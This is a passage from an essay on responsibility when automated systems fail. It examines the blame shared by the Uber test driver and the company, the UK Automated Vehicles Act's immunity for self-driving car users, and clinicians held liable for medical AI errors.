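If the prosecutors are right about what happened, the case for holding the test driver responsible is strong. They say she was watching a television programme, which nobody made her do. Uber had taught her in her first week of training that drivers were not allowed to use phones, and it could dismiss them for breaking the rule. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch video. She could not have foreseen that Herzberg would be on Mill Avenue that night, but she knew that someone might be. She and other drivers told investigators that they routinely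 met people crossing outside crosswalks.

Tracing also requires that the earlier choice made a difference. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that would have prevented the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article about the case, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. The NTSB's estimate partly answers that question, because the driver would have had longer than an instant if she had been watching.

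The estimate may still be generous. Uber expected its drivers to step in only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An attentive overseer might therefore have spent one or two of those seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake, which a person driving an ordinary car has no reason to do. Even if Vasquez had been watching, she might not have saved Herzberg, though she would probably have slowed the car.

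That doubt matters more to a charge of homicide than to one of endangerment, because only homicide requires that her negligence caused the death. Endangerment concerns the risk she created, and she created one each time she took her eyes off the road for several seconds, whether or not anyone was crossing.

She may also have misjudged the risk. According to a defence motion described in Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*, Uber told its drivers that the Volvo's automatic braking was always on. If that is true, she thought the car had a protection it lacked, and she is less to blame than someone who knew that nothing else would stop it. But she was in the car because the technology could fail, so her belief does not fully excuse her for neglecting to watch the road.

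### Tracing the crash to Uber

Uber's managers also made free choices that led to the crash. They put one person in each car instead of two, switched off the Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it, and installed cameras facing the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. These decisions affected every car in the test fleet, and the managers had more time to make them than the driver had to react that night.

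Uber also had evidence that drivers used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it examined some of the recordings and found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct, so Uber had good reason to suspect that other drivers were breaking it too. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

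Uber could say that it had a clear rule, three weeks of training and a good technical reason to hold off braking. A prototype that brakes violently for imaginary obstacles is also dangerous, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing the brakes might be technically reasonable. But the less a company trusts its software to brake, the more it relies on the driver, and the harder it is to justify giving her less help.

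Uber could have taken better precautions before the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, its cars again had two people in them. Engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that the Volvo's braking could stay on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and sent a report to her supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. Uber had created a job in which lapses were predictable and had done too little to catch them or limit the damage.

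### How both can be at fault

An act can be both free and predictable. A shop that leaves its till open all day can predict that somebody will steal from it, and whoever does so is still a thief. Uber's defenders might assume otherwise and say that the company is not to blame because Vasquez freely picked up her phone. Her defenders might make the same assumption and say that she is not to blame because the company made lapses predictable.

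Vasquez's case is closer to that of a lifeguard at a swimming pool. Suppose the manager replaces two lifeguards with one, knows that some lifeguards look at their phones, and never checks whether this one does. A child drowns while the lifeguard is watching a film on a phone. Both are at fault, and neither one's fault excuses the other. The lifeguard had a duty to watch the water and could have put the phone away, and the manager had a duty not to let a child's life depend on one bored person's self-control.

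Vasquez and Uber are to blame for different things. If the prosecutors' account is right, Vasquez is to blame for looking away that night. Uber was at fault for running its tests so that one driver looking away could kill someone, and this would have been wrong even if no one had been hit. Fining Uber would not have made Vasquez's conduct any better.

The conditions of her work should still reduce how much we blame her. The prosecutor's remark about having one job leaves out what makes that job hard. Steering an ordinary car takes constant small corrections, which help to hold the driver's attention, while Vasquez had almost nothing to do except stay ready. Her task was more difficult than ordinary driving, which is a good reason for leniency but not a full excuse, because an ordinary person in her seat could have kept away from a screen. The 18 drivers whom Uber caught show that the temptation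 was common but not that it was irresistible, and nobody knows how many drivers resisted it.

Those drivers also show how much luck affected her punishment. They broke the same rule, and the worst that happened to any of them at Uber was dismissal. Vasquez was convicted because someone was in the road. Kiener's two lorry drivers also differ only in luck, but neither did anything wrong, whereas Vasquez and her colleagues apparently did. If the law is to punish her for what she could control, it should punish the risk she took, and endangerment comes much closer to that than homicide.

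Probation for endangerment therefore seems defensible if she was watching television, but less so if she was reading messages that Uber required her to monitor. In either case, it was unfair for her conviction to be the only official response to Herzberg's death. That would make her a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, even though she was at fault. After the Yavapai letter, Smith said that Uber should publicly apologise and explain what had gone wrong. It would have been reasonable to require this of the company whether or not it had committed a crime.

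### Did she choose the risk by taking the job?

One might trace Vasquez's responsibility back even further, to her decision to take the job. She was an adult who applied to watch an experimental car, knowing that it might fail. Perhaps she chose the machine and its dangers in doing so, and therefore can't complain about the arrangement.

The driver had learned about the software's limitations in training and knew that it was unfinished. But when she took the job, each car carried two people, and a colleague could have noticed a pedestrian or told her to put the phone away. Uber switched her to working alone four months later. If the defence is right about the Volvo's braking, she was also misinformed about what the car would do in an emergency. And Uber could hardly have warned her properly about complacency, since the NTSB found that the company did not adequately recognise the danger itself.

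Vasquez also chose to stay after the change, but how much that choice matters depends on what other work she could have found. Before she began driving for Uber, she had spent more than four years in prison for two felonies, attempted armed robbery and making false statements to obtain unemployment benefits. Many employers turn away people with such records. If she could easily have found similar work, staying suggests that she accepted the new conditions. If leaving meant months without an income, staying shows only that she preferred working alone to unemployment, and Uber can't treat that as approval of its decision.

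Pay would matter in a similar way. Suppose a company paid test drivers well above the usual rate for driving and told them plainly that part of the money was for the strain of constant watching and the legal risk if they failed. A driver who took that offer would have a weaker complaint about how hard the work was than one who earned ordinary driving wages. High pay can strengthen a driver's duty to be careful, but it can't entitle an employer to take fewer precautions for people in the street, who, like Herzberg, haven't agreed to the danger.

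She had little power to change the conditions. She could not put a second person back in the car, reconnect the Volvo's brakes or make a supervisor review the recordings. It was only after the crash that Uber introduced a procedure letting any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. According to reporting that Phoenix New Times describes, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, had emailed his superiors five days before the crash about frequent minor crashes and managers who ignored safety concerns. A test driver had little reason to expect managers to take her concerns more seriously.

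Taking the job gave Vasquez a duty to watch the road, and she had enough control to do much of it. She could have left her phone out of sight, taken the wheel whenever she felt unsure, or told a supervisor that she was struggling to concentrate. But agreeing to watch the car did not mean agreeing to how Uber had built and staffed it, so her employment contract adds very little to the case against her. Her use of the phone is enough to blame her for looking away, but it does not help Uber explain why it left her alone with a car that would not brake hard for a woman in its path.

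## British law's immunity for the person in a self-driving car

Vasquez had to watch a car that seldom needed her, a job people do badly. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that propose law reforms, concluded that if a car can drive itself safely without anyone watching it, the law should let the person in the driving seat look away and should not punish them for what they then miss. If the car isn't safe enough for that, they are an ordinary driver and must watch. Parliament adopted most of this scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

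### A line between watching and not watching

People who have stopped paying attention to the road can do little about an imminent collision, so the Commissions say that they "should not be held accountable for failing to notice problems". The Commissions thought that a person either pays attention or doesn't, so they wanted a sharp legal line between assisted driving and self-driving, with nobody left half-responsible. They wanted this line even though engineers see automation as a matter of degree and a very good assistance system may feel much like a self-driving one.

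Under their test, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The car may still issue a "transition demand", a request that the person take over within a set time. A person can be ready for such a request without monitoring, just as people can respond to a fire alarm without watching it.

The Commissions set three criteria for a fair demand to take over driving. It must be clear and reach several senses. One person in six has a hearing impairment, so the car should vibrate as well as flash and chime. The demand must also leave the person enough time to grasp what is happening on the road. And if the person doesn't respond, the car must limit the danger itself, at least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

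It is uncertain how much time a person needs to take over the driving. The Commissions note that, according to reviews of the research, about ten seconds may be enough, though this depends on many factors. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 310 metres in that time. Some respondents to their consultation doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without a much longer warning. Others wanted shorter periods for urgent dangers. The Commissions left the figure to the regulator, and would require each company to show that its period is long enough.

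These criteria give practical content to Hart's idea of a fair opportunity. Ruth got no such warning about the vial.

### The German and French rules

German law lets a driver turn away from the road while the car drives itself, but she must stay ready to perceive what is going on. She must take over when the car prompts her to, or when "obvious circumstances" show that the system is outside the conditions it was built for. German legislators mentioned important road signs and bad weather as possible examples. French law requires the person in the seat to obey police officers' signals and make way for emergency vehicles, even if the car has not prompted her.

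The Commissions rejected both rules because following them would be too much for someone who may legitimately be doing something else. A person reading a book is unlikely to see a road sign or notice that the car has ignored it, and someone who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. The Commissions also rejected an engineering standard under which the person is expected to deal with a burst tyre, because even drivers who are paying attention often panic and brake hard.

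They also worried that lawmakers might base such lists on what the software cannot do, rather than on what a distracted person can do. Companies could then blame users for the system's failures, which would create a moral crumple zone by statute. Under the Commissions' scheme, a car that can't cope with an ambulance qualifies as self-driving only if it recognises this and demands in good time that the user take over. The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* summarises the British government's draft principles, under which the vehicle itself is also expected to respond to the emergency services.

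The French rule may help an ambulance get through sooner, if most people hear sirens and know they have to react. But after a crash, a court would have to decide what this particular user heard or ought to have heard. She could protect herself only by listening for sirens throughout the journey, which is a form of monitoring.

France also gives drivers immunity for what the car does and makes the manufacturer pay the fines, but only if the driver followed the system's terms of use when switching it on. The Commissions feared that manufacturers would respond by writing ever longer terms. A clause might forbid use in heavy rain, for instance, and leave the user to judge whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Commissions preferred a system that cannot be switched on when the rain is too heavy for it.

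### What the Act gives and takes back

As of late 2026, nobody can rely on the immunity, because ministers have not brought sections 46 to 49 into force. Section 99 leaves the starting date to regulations. The official publisher, TSO, lists two sets, *Commencement No. 1* from December 2025 and *Commencement No. 2* from April 2026, but these started other provisions. Digital Policy Alert describes those provisions as rules on tampering with vehicle software and permits for automated passenger services. The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, still marks the scheme for authorising cars as not in force. Ministers can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Consultation on the draft statement ran until 9 September 2026, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2026).

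Section 46 defines the "user-in-charge", the person the immunity will protect. She is in an authorised car with an authorised feature switched on, and is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. It doesn't matter whether she owns the car or is watching the road.

Under section 47 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven while it is driving itself. This protection can continue briefly after she takes over. If the car has already caused the problem, she cannot be convicted unless her own driving then falls below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The Law Commissions give the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street. A user who takes the wheel is immediately driving in the wrong direction, and it would be absurd to convict her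 for that.

Section 48 lists the exceptions. The person in the car loses her immunity when a properly issued transition demand runs out, but keeps it if the offence happens because the car didn't deal safely with her failure to respond. She is also liable if she leaves the car illegally parked, if it enters a toll road without payment, or if she knows that someone has deliberately tampered with it so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. The Commissions imagined someone warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer so that the car doesn't detect freezing conditions.

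For everything else, section 49 treats her as the driver. She must be fit to drive, and the Commissions expected her to insure the car, check its load and make sure children wear seat belts.

Suppose Daniel is on a motorway in an authorised car that gives ten seconds' notice.

| Time | What happens | Daniel's position |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | He switches the feature on and opens a printed report | He becomes the user-in-charge |
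| 8:11:00 | The car breaks the speed limit | He commits no offence |
| 8:20:00 | The car detects a flood ahead, flashes, chimes and shakes his seat | He is still immune, but has ten seconds to take over |
| 8:20:10 | He is still reading; the car alerts him that time is up | His immunity ends |
| 8:20:25 | The car stops in its lane with its hazard lights on | He may be guilty of stopping unlawfully on a motorway |

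If Daniel takes the wheel at 8:20:06, he becomes the driver at once. If the car had already moved too close to a lorry and he hits it two seconds later, section 47 protects him as long as he did as well as a careful driver reasonably could in that situation. The Commissions chose this standard because people find it hard to return to driving after doing something else. On the wording of section 48, however, he loses this protection if the collision happens at 8:20:12, and he has to rely on the ordinary law of driving offences. It therefore matters a great deal whether ten seconds is long enough to return to driving.

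If he ignores the demand and the car speeds into the flood instead of slowing down, he keeps his immunity, because the car has failed to do what the regulator required. He only has to produce enough evidence to raise the car's failure as an issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But section 51 makes him prove that he was the user-in-charge and, unless he is relying on the car's failure, that no demand had run out. He can hardly prove either without the car's records. The Commissions recommended that cars record when the feature goes on and off, and that companies give users access to the relevant data. Without those records and access to them, an innocent user could be in as weak a position as Ruth, whose employer held the logs.

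It seems fair to hold Daniel responsible for ignoring a demand that met the three criteria, since he only had to respond to an alarm. But his punishment will depend on luck. If his car finds a safe and legal place to stop, he commits no offence, but if it stops in a live lane, he may face a charge of careless or even dangerous driving. The Commissions did not make missing a demand an offence in itself because they wanted flexibility, as a missed demand will matter less when cars get better at stopping safely. Still, a penalty for ignoring the demand would be closer to what he controlled, as endangerment was in Vasquez's case.

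A user who has a stroke during the ten seconds is not at fault, but section 48 makes no exception for her. She would need a general criminal defence, and English law may classify a loss of control with an internal cause as insanity. The Commissions called this clearly unsatisfactory and wanted to reform it for all drivers.

### The company, the operator and the insurer

The Act requires every authorised car to have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that may be the manufacturer or the software developer. Under section 6, this company has general responsibility for keeping the car able to pass the self-driving test, and it must have the money and competence to do so. If the car breaks a traffic rule, ministers can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

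When a self-driving car stopped in a box junction, the Commissions wanted a regulator to find out why and then choose a response, from a warning to taking the cars off the road. They did not want the company fined £130 each time, as a human driver would be. They would reserve criminal charges for companies and managers who mislead the regulator about safety or withhold information from it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result.

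A victim's family might object that a human driver could go to prison for the same driving. The Commissions reply that a system built on learning from mistakes will prevent more deaths. That is plausible for a company that was honest and careful. But such a company has to explain itself mainly to a regulator, and Kiener thinks the victims are owed an explanation too.

Some cars will drive with nobody in charge inside them. Their occupants will just be passengers, and under section 12 a licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on the journey. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates victims, who don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

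### Excusing people who chose the car

Most users-in-charge will have bought or leased the car and switched on the self-driving feature themselves, so they are adopters as well as overseers. Under the rule Matthias described for ordinary machines, they would accept responsibility for what the car does by operating it according to the manual. The Act excuses them anyway, so the immunity can't depend on the overseer having had no choice about using the machine.

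The immunity has two other grounds. A user who is reading has very little control over what the car does next, and the state has promised her that she may read, so prosecuting her for inattention would be dishonest. There is also a commercial reason. The law firm DAC Beachcroft told the Commissions that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to keep watching, which would defeat one of the purposes of the car.

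Both grounds usually apply, but not always. Suppose Daniel happens to look up and sees a child in the road. The car isn't slowing down and he has time to brake, but he goes back to his report. He knew what was about to happen and could have prevented it, so he is as blameworthy as the conscript who ignored the alarm. But because the car never issued a request for him to take over, section 47 appears to protect him from conviction.

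There are reasons not to prosecute even Daniel. Prosecutors could seldom prove what a user had seen, and punishing users for ignoring what they saw might push cautious ones back into constant watching. Suddenly grabbing the wheel can also cause crashes. But these reasons don't make Daniel's conduct any better. The Act is an imperfect guide to blame because it protects some people who deserve no sympathy.

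### Paying for a risk without taking the blame

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) defend a similar division between blame and cost. They argue that convicting someone of causing a death by inattention, when he never had a real chance to prevent it, is a form of defamation because the state says something false about him.

They would accept a duty to watch and intervene while automated cars are new, provided it reduces accidents and people can fulfil it. They doubt that people could do so for long. German cars averaged one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres. If automated cars do better than that, an idle user would have to stay alert for an accident she might never encounter in a lifetime of driving.

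Users still put other people at risk by travelling in cars, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think users may have to pay for that. Since all users take much the same risk, they argue, all should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend on mileage. They reject holding the user whose car crashes personally to blame, because he did nothing the others didn't do and was just unlucky.

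The British scheme comes close to this, since it combines immunity for the user with compulsory insurance. Requiring insurance seems fair even for somebody who lives far from a bus route and has little choice about using a car, because she benefits from the journeys and a premium is much easier to bear than a conviction. But an employee whose boss tells her to ride in the car didn't choose the risk, and the business gets most of the benefit, so the argument gives no reason to make her pay for it.

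After a crash, the Commissions would still require the user to exchange details and, where the law demands it, report the accident to the police. This seems reasonable to ask of someone who was present but not at fault, and it is much milder than blaming them.

### Those the immunity leaves out

Companies including Waymo and Wayve planned trials in London for 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. Sections 46 to 49 would not give immunity to a test driver like Vasquez, because her car would not be authorised and, under section 1, a car isn't travelling autonomously while someone monitors it, ready to step in at once.

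This follows from the Commissions' sharp distinction, but fits badly with their reason for drawing it, which was that the law should not make unrealistic demands on people's ability to notice things. A test driver finds passive watching as hard as anyone else does. Nobody has promised her that she may look away, so she can still be at fault if she does. But if the law relies on her attention, it should also require her employer to help her maintain it, and sections 46 to 49 contain no such requirement.

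Someone who drives for a living gets the same immunity as a private owner once her employer's car is authorised. That is an advantage of a rule that ignores who chose the machine. But she also keeps the driver's other duties, and may have less power than an owner to carry them out. Suppose a delivery firm's depot loads her van overnight, and its fleet manager keeps postponing a software update that the van needs to be safe. The Commissions would, for the time being, hold the user-in-charge responsible for checking the load and for the van's roadworthiness. It would be fair to blame her for setting off with a pallet visibly hanging out of the back, but not for an update she had no authority to install.

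The immunity in section 47 also covers only offences and penalty charges, so it would not protect a driver's job. An employer could still order its drivers to watch the road throughout a shift, which the Commissions thought unrealistic, and dismiss one who looked away, even though the state had judged that nobody needed to watch.

Section 46 does not protect remote staff either, because it covers only people inside the vehicle. The Commissions describe an assistant who looks through a car's cameras and decides whether it can safely mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass. They note that staff doing this work report boredom and motion sickness, and that distances are hard to judge on a flat screen. The licensed operator sensibly has general responsibility, but an employer may still blame an assistant who approves the wrong manoeuvre.

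People who drive cars with assistance systems are by far the largest group left out of the immunity. They must watch the road, and the Act offers them protection from being misled. From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" in marketing only for vehicles that the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves. The Department for Transport (2026) explains in *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* that misleading advertising can persuade drivers that they don't need to pay attention, and that the maximum penalty for breaking the marketing rules is two years in prison.

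A driver who believes such an advertisement and looks away gets no immunity, because the company had no authority to make that promise. But she may be much less to blame than someone who knew the system's limits. If she had good reason to trust the company, a court should consider that when sentencing her, and the company should be held responsible for telling her she could stop watching.

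## Clinicians given an AI system by their hospital

National Health Service (NHS) guidance in England says that a health professional using medical AI must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it, even though someone else usually bought the software. The Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, is designed to excuse people for not watching a car that drives itself. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the professional to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. A liability sink absorbs the legal consequences of the software's mistakes.

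Lawton and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which software takes a patient's electronic data and recommends a treatment. A clinician, who has also talked to the patient and examined him, either accepts the recommendation or makes her own decision. She may not know how the software reached its answer, or that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Lawton and colleagues explain how the law can turn her into a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over.

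### Why patients sue the doctor

Suppose the software recommends the wrong treatment, the clinician accepts it, and it harms the patient. In England, the patient could sue the clinician, the hospital or the software company, but the patient's lawyers would probably build the case around the clinician.

To win a negligence claim against a clinician, a patient must prove that she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional and that this injured him. Because she was the last person to act, he needs less evidence about what caused the injury than he would against anyone who acted earlier. If she was negligent, the hospital that employs her is vicariously liable, so he can expect someone to be able to pay. But the hospital's liability depends on hers, so even if it pays all the damages, it does so because a court found her at fault.

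The patient could also claim that the hospital was negligent, for instance because it never trained its staff to use the software. That takes more evidence, and suing the company that supplied the software is harder still. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products, but the patient has to identify and prove the defect, which is expensive when nobody can say how the software works. Software supplied without hardware doesn't seem to count as a product under the Act. If it came with hardware, the court considers whether the product was defective when the company supplied it, and so ignores later updates and anything the software has learned since. The company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

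A clinician who loses in court can ask the company that sold the AI system to contribute to the damages. She then has to show that the company is liable to the patient, which is as hard for her as it would have been for the patient. The company's contract with the hospital may also rule out such claims. If so, the people who agreed to the contract gave up her best chance of sharing the cost without involving her.

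None of this shows that the clinician deserves blame. A patient's lawyers decide whom to sue based on what they can prove and who can pay, and the clinician may be much less at fault than the people who tested or bought the software.

Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pool the risk through insurance, but they would also change what the software does. A diabetes system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, rather than recommend insulin. The clinician and patient would then discuss the options. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understood, and that reformed product liability law could deal with false information from the software.

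This would help, but perhaps less than they hope. If the screen shows a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack with one drug and 10 per cent with another, that is more or less a recommendation. A clinician who can't check the figures is in much the same position as before.

### To follow or to override

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that estimates whether a spot on a chest scan is cancer. Nadia, a radiologist there, had no say in the purchase but must read the tool's result before signing each report. The tool rates a spot on one patient's lung as probably cancer and recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample with a needle. Nadia thinks the spot is an old scar.

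| | The tool is right: it is cancer | The tool is wrong: it is a scar |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia follows it** | Doctors treat the cancer early. Nobody has been harmed, so nobody is exposed | The needle punctures the patient's lung. Nadia and the hospital are exposed, but she has a good defence if experts recommend the tool. The company is exposed only if the patient can prove a defect |
| **Nadia overrides it** | The cancer grows for a year. Nadia is the most exposed, and the hospital must pay if she was negligent. The company is safe | The patient avoids a needless biopsy. Nobody is exposed, and nobody may notice that she was right |

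If Nadia follows the tool and the biopsy injures the patient, the court will ask whether a competent radiologist could have ordered the biopsy. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, provided that opinion is logically defensible. Following the tool will normally count as reasonable if NICE, which issues national guidance to the health service, has backed it. A court would be more likely to find Nadia negligent if the instructions said not to use the tool on patients like this one.

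If Nadia overrides the tool and the spot turns out to be cancer, the hospital's records will show that the tool flagged it and she disagreed. That doesn't make her negligent. Berz argues that a doctor who departs from a properly endorsed tool should have to explain why, and that unease about the tool is not enough. If Nadia went back to an old scan and found the same spot, apparently unchanged after five years, she has a good explanation and was careful but unlucky. If she dismissed the result without a second look because the tool had been irritating her all week, she was at fault, even though someone else bought it.

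The risks are different when the tool classifies a spot as harmless but the doctor is worried about it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his rates it as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have trusted his own judgement.

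It is hard to blame the doctor for trusting a source he had good reason to think was better than he was. But a biopsy would have settled the question, and one of the two possible mistakes was much worse than the other. Berz thinks that when the stakes are high and a system doesn't explain its answer intelligibly, a doctor may have a duty to investigate further. A doctor who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore does best to order the biopsy whether or not the tool flags a problem, and some patients will undergo biopsies mainly to protect the doctor.

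In a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, a medical policy journal, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a co-author describe two opposite errors: relying on AI when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. Doctors have to avoid both without knowing how the system works. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes Myers as saying that this places "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" and adds pressure to always be right. In Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (2025), he compares it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying them.

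Their article makes an argument without measuring how many doctors burn out because of AI, but its remedies are sensible. They want hospitals to give doctors checklists, let them practise on simulated patients, record what happens after they accept or reject the AI's advice, and tell them the results. Nadia would then learn when she was right to override the tool, as well as when she was wrong. A hospital that doesn't collect this information is asking her to judge when to trust the tool without the evidence she needs to improve.

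### What mock jurors think

Several experiments have tested how ordinary people judge doctors in Nadia's position. The most direct is a randomised study led by Michael Bernstein and published in NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. He had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case, and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died in the other.

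The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. The results for the brain bleed were:

| What participants were told | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56 per cent |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50 per cent |
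| AI also missed it, with figures on how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33 per cent |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75 per cent |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case, but he was considerably more likely to lose the case if his hospital had bought an AI system that found the bleed than if it had bought no system.

Some of this difference is fair. A radiologist who gets a warning has a better chance of finding the bleed, and if he ignores it, he is a little like the guard who ignores a working alarm. But how much a warning should count against him depends on how many false ones he gets. If the system flags ten healthy brains for every bleed, he should dismiss most of its flags, yet jurors hear only about the one he should have believed. Bernstein suspects that people think AI gets everything right, and says that participants who knew its error rates were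 more sympathetic to the radiologist. A court that hears about the warning should also hear about the error rates.

The hospital's procedures also affect how people judge the doctor. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors considered the same brain bleed, which the AI had again detected. If the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75 per cent found that he had failed in his duty to the patient. If he had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 53 per cent did. A hospital that bought the system to get through more scans may not allow time for a second reading. In the same article, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have reason to avoid disagreeing with AI, and that patients then face anxiety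 and further tests as a result.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested treatment decisions instead of missed diagnoses. In their scenario, a doctor consults an AI system that the hospital uses routinely, then gives a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the treatment harms her. The participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

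| Group and dose given | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, unusual | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors, unusual | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every row, a doctor who gave the same dose with the same result got a higher rating if the AI had recommended that dose. The differences are small, and two could be due to chance (German adults' ratings of the unusual dose and German doctors' ratings of the standard one). An earlier American experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), found the same pattern with larger gaps. Even doctors who give the standard treatment may be judged more harshly because a machine that someone else installed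 recommended a different treatment.

These participants read short stories and did not hear rival experts or argue with other jurors. The experiments show what people tend to think about doctors who disagree with AI. That is useful to a hospital's lawyers, but it can't show what doctors deserve.

### The doctor's duty to her patient

There is a good case for holding clinicians responsible anyway. When Nadia reads a patient's scan, she owes him care because he is her patient. If a hospital switched to a cheaper surgical thread, a surgeon who saw it fraying could not use it and then blame the purchasing department. The patient didn't choose the thread either, and he has even less power over it than the surgeon does. Some doctors accept the same responsibility when they use AI. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*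 said that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient killed himself, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

This argument shows that Nadia must keep thinking after the tool gives its answer. It doesn't show that she is responsible for every failure of the tool, because her duty is to take reasonable care, and careful people still miss things. A surgeon isn't at fault if thread that looked perfect snaps a week later. The psychiatrist's statement is true of a colleague who trusted the machine blindly, but not of one who interviewed the patient properly and had sound reasons to agree with the machine.

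The hospital can also make reasonable care impossible. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys an accurate system, turns its doctors into "controllers" of the system's output, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker than diagnosing. Soon the doctors only have time to agree with it. They still have a duty to object, and they have more authority than Ruth had in her warehouse, because a doctor is harder to replace than a packer. But if they object and nothing changes, the clinic is to blame for the mistakes they had no time to catch.

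Clinicians can also get information about their patients that the software doesn't have. Nadia can find out that the patient once had pneumonia, which might explain a scar, and a diabetes doctor can ask whether her patient is afraid of needles. It is fair to expect them to use this information. They usually know much less about the tool itself, such as which patients it was trained on, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible for weaknesses that only the company or the hospital could have discovered.

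This ground for responsibility may be weakening. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on an August 2026 article in JAMA, a leading medical journal, in which the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that AI already outperforms doctors at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They add that AI may do better alone than with a doctor supervising it. Khosla's investments in technology may bias him, but Berz also cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 per cent of doctors. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate still, because people and AI made different mistakes.

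If AI really does better alone, a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge of it is harming patients, and it would be perverse to blame her for deferring to it. But the better the system is, the stronger her reason for overriding it has to be. However, Berz points out that a system that beats the average doctor may not beat her.

Patients may want an answer from a person, however accurate the system is. On Kiener's view, Nadia owes the man with the undiagnosed cancer an explanation even if she isn't at fault. She can tell him why she thought the spot was a scar, but only the company can tell him how the tool was tested, and only the hospital can tell him why it bought the tool. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against whoever controls the system's records if they fail to keep or disclose them. This focus on who controlled the records matters to a doctor who needs them to explain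 herself.

### Sharing the responsibility

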